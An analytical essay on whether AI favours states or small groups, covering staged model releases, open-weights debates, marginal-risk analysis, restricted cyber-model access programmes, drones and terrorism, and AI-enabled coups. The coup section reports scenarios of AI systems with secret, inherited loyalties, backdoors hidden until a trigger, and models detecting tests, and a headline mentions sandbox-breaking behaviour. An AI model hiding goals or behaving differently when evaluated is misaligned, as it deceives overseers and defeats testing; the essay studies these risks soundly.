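OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Larger models tended to write better text, so OpenAI planned to learn from each model before publishing the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become warier of what they read. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI.

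OpenAI sorted possible abusers into three tiers: unskilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. It then watched public forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning. That talk had declined by mid-May, and by November OpenAI had seen no large-scale misuse. This is fair evidence about the two lower tiers, whose members often discuss their plans in public, but almost no evidence about the top one. OpenAI acknowledged this, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

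Some of the partners' results were less comforting. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain picked the most readable three or four of every 20 fake news stories that a model produced and showed them to people. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, close to that for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it produced text consistent with the ideology of each.

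OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy in a test where half the texts were machine-written. It would be less useful where synthetic text is rare. If one article in a hundred is synthetic, and the detector misclassifies about 5% of each kind, it will flag about five genuine articles for every synthetic one.

Some critics thought the delay was pointless. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, built and published their own version of GPT-2, partly to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated the model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* reports an interview in which Gokaslan pointed out that people who find a software flaw often keep it quiet for only about a month.

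Others thought the delay was harmful because it kept tools from defenders. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and argued that the best detector of such text was the model that generated it. OpenAI's tests partly contradicted this, because OpenAI got better results from a different kind of model that does not generate text. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, saying that these models were not dangerous. When his team published one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for more openness.

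OpenAI conceded that once it had described the method and released the smaller versions, secrecy would not stop a motivated group. The lack of visible misuse does not settle who was right, because the delay may have helped or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The second explanation looks more likely now that far better open models exist. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, described the delay as a way to buy time and suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Testers picked by the developer might fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

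Staging a release also depends on keeping the weights secret in the meantime. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### When publishing helps the defender

OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also drew on computer security in their arguments. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the comparison between AI and computer security was sound. Their framework covers only the security effects of publishing and leaves out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress.

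How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or learning it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they can use the knowledge. That depends on whether they read and understand research, how much else they would need, and whether they can turn a defensive finding to offensive use, for example by studying a detector to evade it.

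Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight helps groups just below the research frontier. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. A state with its own AI laboratory might gain little from published weights, while a small group with some technical skill saves the cost of training. This fits the claim about small groups if the claim means that they narrow the gap with states.

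How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether they already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. Publication must bring more people to work on a solution, a good solution must exist, and defenders must be able to spread it at reasonable cost.

Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. The case for disclosure is weaker for physical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build defenses such as bunkers.

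Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often resembles the locks more than the software. In one early case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect a fake voice, but somebody would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. The main defenders are often large technology companies. These employ many AI researchers and could probably have discovered a published insight themselves, so they gain less from publication than a weaker attacker does. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

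They also reject the common defence that somebody else will publish soon anyway. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good answer when everyone in a field uses everyone else as an excuse to publish. It is weaker when some developers will publish regardless, because one developer's restraint may then achieve little beyond a delay. Commey's 2026 model of withholding is meant to calculate how long that delay is, and for whom.

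### How the balance changes with investment

Even for a single type of attack, the offence–defence balance can depend on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) with "zero-days", software flaws that an attacker knows about but the defender does not.

Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random and independently, and the defender closes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to be left with

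S = A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

A new tool that doubles the number of flaws each side finds therefore helps the attacker if each was finding two (the attacker's usable flaws rise from 1.6 to 2.4), but leaves the attacker with none if each was finding five. When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. When both put in a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, and few are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions, where a wall along half a border gives much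 less than half the protection of a complete one.

The formula also applies to unequal opponents. To expect one usable flaw, an attacker has to find about 1.1 flaws if the defender has found one, two if the defender has found five, and all ten if the defender has found nine. A defender who invests heavily in finding flaws can therefore make an attack too difficult for a small group. This supports the view that strong AI can protect people from weaker AI, but only if defenders use it, because a defender who does nothing leaves every flaw open.

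The model is deliberately simple. The defender does better than in the model if both sides use similar tools and so find similar flaws, and worse if programmers keep adding new flaws or organisations are slow to install patches. The pattern also holds only if the defender can eventually cover nearly all the points of attack, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible in missile defence. In 2019 they noted that people still found flaws that automated tools missed. They called the short-term effect of better tools ambiguous, and expected defenders to win in the long run if the tools could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

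### Structured access and the LLaMA leak

In 2020 OpenAI made GPT-3 available only as a service on its own servers, rather than releasing the model itself in stages as it had with GPT-2. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this kind of hosted access its name. It argued that a developer has to restrict what people can do with a system and also stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it, and that both are easier in the cloud than on a user's own machine. Hosting therefore gives the developer an option between publishing a dangerous capability and keeping the whole system secret.

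The drawback is that the developer decides who gets access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends such programmes for academics, who cannot afford to train large models, but warns that they could entrench inequalities between researchers. Safeguards on hosted models are also unreliable. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), and researchers have shown that this can weaken its safeguards.

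In February 2023 Meta tried something in between. It announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week somebody had posted a download link on a public forum, and copies spread through peer-to-peer networks. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta in June to complain about the leak. In July Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, which anyone could download and use for most commercial purposes.

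LLaMA showed that a licence does little to control a file once many people have it. Anyone who downloads a model also avoids the cost of training it. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that open weights, together with smaller and more efficient models, undermine any regulation that relies on tracking large computing clusters.

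### Dangerous capabilities or concentrated power

By late 2023 both sides had set out their cases at length. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses.) This claim was more about future models than about Llama 2. They accepted that open release has benefits, including outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI. For the riskiest models, they wanted developers to pursue those benefits by other means, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors.

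The opposing argument is that closed models give too much power to whoever controls them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may and may not do. As people come to rely on such models for information and communication, this gives the developer considerable power over everyone else. Open weights let others set different rules. They also reduce the risk that thousands of products fail in the same way because they depend on one model. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The paper does acknowledge, however, that open weights do nothing to reduce concentration in the chip and computing markets, and that few organisations can afford to train a large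 model from scratch.

Governments can gain power from closed models too. If the law allows only licensed companies to hold capable models, officials decide who gets a licence. Kembery, who favours controls on access, accepts that over-regulation could entrench the values of some actors at the expense of others. This is a milder version of the problem with Bostrom's surveillance system, which protects the public only if the people running it behave well.

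These positions are compatible. Seger and colleagues are mainly worried about a threshold of harm, while Kapoor and colleagues, in this part of their argument, are mainly worried about the distribution of power. Someone could agree with both, and want open weights up to some level of capability and closed weights beyond it. The dispute is then about how much danger a particular model adds.

### The marginal-risk framework

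To answer that question, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing one type of misuse at a time. They worked through the steps for using AI to find software flaws and for making fake sexual images of real people. The table gives their analysis of software flaws.

| Step | What the analyst establishes | Finding software flaws, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers automate the search for flaws |
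| 2. Existing risk | How bad the problem is without open models | Attackers need only one flaw, and free tools already help them search |
| 3. Existing defences | What already protects people | Several layers of security; defenders run the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of successful malicious use; dark-web sellers advertise tools, but it is unclear whether these use open models |
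| 5. Ease of defence | How well society could respond to the addition | Language models also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty | What the conclusion assumes | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in them, and better models do not greatly change the offence–defence balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, and comparing open models with hosted ones did not change that conclusion much. A company can monitor how people use a model it hosts, but it may not be able to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same, because both may type identical requests.

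The method can also count against openness. For fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no particular skill make them of a specific person on a laptop, and there were already many victims.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, for example, did not provide evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But if nobody has good evidence either way, developers cannot use the framework to decide whether to publish in the meantime. This matters a great deal because nobody can reverse publication. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also does not weigh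 risks against benefits, covers only kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of, and cannot make developers and online platforms cooperate.

The sixth step is now the most outdated. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives reason to expect that better tools *will* change the balance between attack and defence, perhaps favouring attackers first. AI-assisted hacking has been an established practice since late 2025, so anyone filling in the table today would have to start from different evidence.

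### When small risks add up

The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that an amateur team has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task with the tools of 2023, and that each new open model adds two percentage points. A developer that compares its model with the best one already available, and tolerates an increase of up to three points, will publish every time. After ten such releases, the team's chance is 21%. If a hundred such teams tried each year, the expected number of successes per year would rise from one to 21.

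*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that developers state their choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators need to set a tolerable level of total risk before anyone measures marginal risk. Otherwise, small increases could add up to a dangerous level of risk without anyone noticing.

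Some companies have gone further and allow themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Oxford-based research centre GovAI, explains why this can raise the total risk. A company can easily misjudge a rival's model or its safeguards. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. And a single company that lowers its standards could lead many others to do the same at once. A blunter post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe gave a similar reason for ignoring what other researchers were about to publish.

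Still, the pre-AI baseline cannot replace the post-AI one. If an equally capable model is already free to download, refusing to publish a second makes hardly anyone safer, however dangerous both are by the standards of 2023. The post-AI baseline measures what one release changes. A government needs the pre-AI baseline, which measures how dangerous the situation has become, to decide whether the whole series of releases should continue, a decision no single developer can make.

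More recent proposals have the same problem. Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. They recognise that comparing models on the day of release cannot show how much harm a model will eventually do. But their threshold rises as closed models improve, so an open model well behind today's best closed model would get lighter checks even though it may be more dangerous than anything that existed in 2024.

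### The NTIA's recommendation

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published the result on 30 July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA considered three approaches: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose the second, recommending that the government not restrict open weights "at this time" but collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act quickly on specific risks.

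The agency had based this on a marginal-risk analysis, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and said it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

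This was a reasonable conclusion for the open models of mid-2024, since nobody had shown that they added much to the most serious risks. The plan to respond later is weaker, because if monitoring reveals that a published model is dangerous, the government can restrict the next one, but people will already have copies of the first. Monitoring therefore protects the public only if the warning signs appear in models that can't yet do great harm.

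In August 2025 OpenAI, which had held back GPT-2 for fear of fake news, published the weights of a far more capable model, gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the top models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Both companies are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped them.

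## 2021 to 2026: the case that access and resources favour states and large firms

### The cost of building a frontier model

In 2021 it was still easy to argue that money would matter less for AI than it had for earlier weapons. Sarah Kreps (2021) made that argument in *Democratizing Harm*, written for the Brookings Institution. She pointed out that only a wealthy and capable state can afford the materials and expertise for a nuclear weapon, whereas some AI algorithms were free to copy and adapt. She added that companies and universities did more of the development than governments. By her figures, the US defence sector expected to spend $4 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about half of what investors worldwide had put into self-driving vehicles.

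Kreps was writing mostly about programs that recognise faces, steer drones or generate text, many of which are still cheap. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is expensive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2024 estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. That is ten times the reported cost of GPT-4. The data centres could cost hundreds of billions. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge.

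Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink. A frontier model is expensive to build but cheap to provide to each additional customer, which is typical of a natural monopoly. If AI becomes able to do AI research, the first company to benefit could gain a large lead over the others. A government might also merge the leading projects to keep them secure.

All this favours a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, more than it favours states in general. Most states, like small groups, cannot train a frontier model, so they have to download one or ask a company for access.

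### Running one copy or a thousand

Anyone who downloads an open model avoids the cost of training but still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. A model of that size needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, 1,000 at one byte, and 500 at half a byte, where it loses some accuracy. A typical laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a processor for data centres, has 141, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. That is enough for one copy at one byte per parameter, with some left over for the text the model is working on.

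One copy of a model can power several agents at once, which are programs in which the model works through a task step by step with little supervision. Suppose a server supports 30 agents and costs $25 an hour to rent, though the real figures vary a lot with the task and the market. A small group rents one server, while a state or large firm has a thousand.

| | Small group | State or large firm |
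|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1 | 1,000 |
| Agents running at once | 30 | 30,000 |
| Cost per year | $219,000 | $219 million |
| Time to do 300,000 agent-hours of work | About 14 months | 10 hours |
| Cost of that work | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The two actors have identical weights and pay the same for the job, but one finishes it the same day and the other takes more than a year. A group with $250,000 could in principle rent a thousand servers for ten hours, but it would have to find a cloud company with that many to spare and persuade it to rent them to a customer it doesn't know.

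Developers already use agents in large numbers. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes a demonstration in which an Anthropic engineer asked the company's Fable 5.2 model to build a prototype operating system, and over 1,000 agents worked on it for eight days. If the work could be divided evenly, 30 agents would need about nine months to do it. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, so customers without their own servers can also pay for faster results.

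Forethought's projection goes much further, but it depends mostly on the assumption that models will come to use computation as efficiently as the human brain. If they do, Forethought calculates, an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person.

More copies of an agent help most when the job is to search through a lot of material. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular software flaw, independently of other runs. An attacker who makes 1,000 runs will find the flaw 63% of the time. If the defender has already made 1,000 runs on the same code and fixed what it found, the attacker's chance of finding the flaw still open falls to 23%, and if the defender has made 10,000 runs, to 0.003%. In this case the richer side's extra copies protect people from an attacker who has the same model, but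 only in software that somebody has paid to search.

Extra copies of an agent matter much less when one success is enough. A group that needs only one working design has little use for 29,999 more agents once it has that design. Its only disadvantage may be that it gets the design later than a state would.

### Early access: Glasswing and Daybreak

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic instead gave access to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised all these organisations up to $100 million in total usage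 credits.

Most governments had no access to Claude Mythos at first. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports Politico's interviews with officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only the German agency, the BSI, confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, although Britain's AI Security Institute had. An American bank could therefore use Mythos before the BSI could examine it. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, told Politico it was deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks.

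American banks got access to Mythos before European ones, and on 21 April the head of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, called for all institutions to have it, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. GARP, an association of risk managers, reported that the Federal Reserve's vice chair said banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access.

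On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic allarga l’accesso a Mythos anche all'Europa (e l’Italia)*, again relaying Politico, says the countries include France, Germany and Italy, and that Anthropic had invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use the model.

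A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). The US government then issued an export-control order suspending access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported on 19 June that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, still had the preview version, while ENISA was cut off. Anthropic had decided who got access, but a government could overrule it within days. CEPA, a Washington think tank, had argued in a commentary on Europe's exclusion that American companies could cite the risk of European fines to justify restricting access, and that Washington could cite national security to justify keeping the restrictions.

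By September the public again had access to a current model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as one model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but only organisations in Anthropic's trusted-access programmes could use Mythos. The next pair followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable's filters detect a request to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or to simulate an attack, an older model answers instead. Companies with an enterprise contract could use Mythos through Anthropic's code-scanning product without verification. By the end of the month, verified security teams in the American public sector could also use it on Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S.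 public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers in August 2026. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal test of how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. The table combines the results with the rules on who could apply, as OpenAI published them at the end of November.

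| Access | Who could have it | Advanced requests completed, August test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.6 Sol | Any customer | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved individuals, companies and governments | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved businesses and enterprises | 95.0% |

For these requests, a security researcher with Blue access was hardly better off than the public. The August announcement had offered both tiers to individuals, but by late November OpenAI had stopped taking their applications for Red, although it had given a few of them access as an exception. Buying a contract did not guarantee approval, and customers could not resell access or use it on systems they had no permission to test. OpenAI also considered whether an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, a criterion that a large vendor meets more easily than an unknown freelancer.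 The most capable versions had the fewest users. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group that included the US government, and would not name the other members, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also noted that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so in selecting early users it was partly selecting customers.

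Glasswing and Daybreak are the best evidence that states and large firms get earlier and fuller access to powerful tools. But the 95% figure measures how often a model complied, not how skilled it was. Another OpenAI test asked models to find and report flaws, and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialised version. Much of the advantage Red customers had over the public was therefore permission, which a developer can enforce only on its own servers. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. How long such a lead matters depends on how quickly open models catch up.

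### People, intelligence and the law

States also have complementary resources, such as intelligence services, that they do not share with their customers or publish for download. Kreps describes the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020, apparently by Israel. His convoys varied their routes, times and vehicles. The attackers smuggled a machine gun and a robotic mount into Iran, placed the assembled weapon where his convoy would pass and fired it by remote control. Software recognised his face and corrected for the delay in the signal. Hobbyists can learn to build an automated gun turret from online videos, as Kreps also notes, but it took an intelligence service to find out where Fakhrizadeh would be and get the weapon there unnoticed.

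States can also buy weapons and rehearse attacks without fear of their own police, a protection that individuals lack. Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, went to Ukraine in 2015 and offered a soldier €16,000 for rifles, grenade launchers, detonators and 125 kilograms of TNT, intending to carry out fifteen attacks around the Euro 2016 football championship. The soldier told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead and arrested Moutaux at the border. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) includes the case in its study of smaller wars and terrorism.

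AI may reduce one of these disadvantages. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a bomb-making manual cannot answer questions and that a human teacher might be an informer. A chatbot can answer questions without bringing another person into the plot, although its operator may be watching. This could help more people plan attacks, and plan them better. They would still need materials, a working device and a way to place it undetected. In a September 2025 review cited by Kempkey and colleagues, the analyst David Wells found no public case where generative AI had given terrorists a capability that would have been difficult to get by other means.

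Agents might eventually take over some of the practical work. AI systems have already designed chemical syntheses and run the robotic laboratory equipment to carry them out. But a group would first need a laboratory with this equipment, and Kempkey and colleagues think agents are least developed in physical deployment.

### Drones as a test

Drones are a useful test because small groups could buy the hardware. States had a long head start. The United States first used drones on the battlefield in 2001, and more than 100 militaries used armed or unarmed ones over the next twenty years. Kreps cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by nonstate actors. Almost all took place between August 2016 and March 2020, and 433 were in the Middle East and North Africa. Islamic State flew 300 drone missions in one month in Mosul, about a third of them armed strikes.

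Islamic State, which had no air force, built a crude one from quadcopters bought in shops for $650 each. Kreps compares this price with $22,000 for an American armed drone, which must be a small model, since a Reaper costs tens of millions of dollars. An American commander said the quadcopters lowered his side's morale and gave the enemy a tactical advantage.

The gap with states did narrow, but the harm was limited. Kreps mentions an attack on a residential complex in Iraq in 2017 that injured three people, and an attempt to kill the Iraqi prime minister in 2021 that injured seven members of his security staff. Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017. Drone attacks can also cause disruption when they fail. Hamas tried to attack Israeli targets with small underwater drones. The Israeli navy appears to have destroyed them, but Israel still shut down a natural gas rig, partly because it was hard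 to defend.

The war in Ukraine has changed what counts as an advanced drone. Cheap drones and constant surveillance now inflict very heavy losses on massed tank attacks, which has helped Ukraine resist a larger state. By 2025, some Ukrainian units were using AI that let one operator choose a target while several drones coordinated the strike among themselves. Kempkey and colleagues call this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, though the groups were much smaller than the swarms of hundreds that many experts have in mind. They found no record of operational drones choosing and attacking targets without human input.

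An armed group would struggle to match an army that can replace thousands of lost drones and keep changing its software to get round enemy jamming. Fishman accepts this, and doubts that simple open models are ready to shift the front line in Ukraine, where both sides use concealment and countermeasures. But he worries about their use in a city where nobody expects an attack.

### What armed groups learn from wars

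People can carry battlefield skills to places outside the war zone. Kempkey and colleagues identify two routes. Fighters can travel to a war to learn, or a state can train and equip a group it supports. Either way, people can learn skills that a download doesn't include, such as how to keep a drone working when the enemy is trying to stop it.

The evidence that this already happens is mixed. In 2025 there were reports that people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. But that training cannot explain why drone attacks by Mexican cartels had already increased, from only five in 2020 to 233 two years later and 260 in just the first six months of 2023. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024.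 This help played only a modest role, according to the same reporting, and the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

States also learn from wars. The United States captured an Iranian Shahed drone, copied and improved it, and sent the new version to its forces in the Middle East. Analysts fear that Iran could do the same with captured American drones and pass the improvements on to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

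To judge what this means for terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues use a formula: expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity. If the success rate doubles and the other two factors stay the same, expected harm doubles. They think skills from war zones are likely to raise the success rate soon, and highly likely to do so as AI advances. (On the British intelligence scale they use, "likely" means 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.) They do not expect more attempts, because training does not give people a motive.

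They consider greater severity unlikely at present because the skills that have spread so far are conventional and don't involve AI. That could change if swarm software spreads by the same routes, especially if a group used swarms to disperse chemical or biological agents. Nobody has yet observed such a transfer. The ratings express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, so an increase rated "highly likely" could still be small.

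### How a few insiders could seize a state

Of the resources needed to use powerful tools, staff are the one AI might replace most completely, and in Forethought's view this could make it far easier to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, the coup plotters in Moscow held the nuclear briefcases, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. Heads of state, military officials and AI company executives would be best placed to benefit.

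Unlike a terrorist cell, a small group of this kind succeeds because it is inside a state or company and can take over resources that thousands of others built. The capital, copies and early access that keep outsiders weak would work in its favour.

Forethought's first risk factor is "singular loyalty", in which AI systems openly obey one leader. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order. Automating part of the army could be enough, since a few battalions have carried out past coups when other forces stayed out of the way. These conditions do not exist yet, because no army has replaced its soldiers with machines that can fight unaided, and a person still picks the target even for Ukraine's swarms. Forethought also expects pressure to make military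 systems obey the law as well as their commanders.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and the army eventually buys and deploys one of these systems. Researchers have trained a model to hide its aim until a trigger appears. But in April 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult for someone to insert it into a leading model without colleagues noticing. That safeguard would weaken if AI replaced the colleagues. Testing could also become less reliable. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's two 5.2 models were more likely than its other recent ones to flag a task as a possible test,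 which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This makes a secret loyalty harder to rule out, though it is not evidence of one.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to capabilities such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy, which events in 2026 partly tested. Forethought predicted that developers would withhold advanced hacking tools from the public for safety reasons, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so. But more than a handful of people had access. About 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June, at least two companies had comparable programmes, and outside bodies including the UK institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. A few executives might still have had stronger models or fewer restrictions than any of these users. That kind of gap worries Forethought most and would be the hardest for outsiders to see.

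The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields. A coup without human soldiers would also require capable robots. Forethought judged in 2025 that such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but did not estimate the probability of a coup. Its case is strongest as a warning that if governments automate their armies before settling whom the machines obey, they will remove the check that human soldiers provide without replacing it.

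Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions, which is far more limited than publishing model weights. Publishing weights would not by itself solve the problem, because a president or chief executive with a thousand servers could still run a thousand times as many copies of the same model as a citizen with one server. It would, however, make it harder for leaders to keep a capability secret, and would give their opponents a model they could use.

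### Why a lasting lead does not protect everyone

The evidence on capital, copies and early access counts heavily against the idea that AI helps small groups as much as it helps states. Fishman accepts that states have "innumerable advantages" in developing AI and using its core capabilities, but argues that terrorists do not need to outdo states at this, because they will settle for weapons too crude for most armies.

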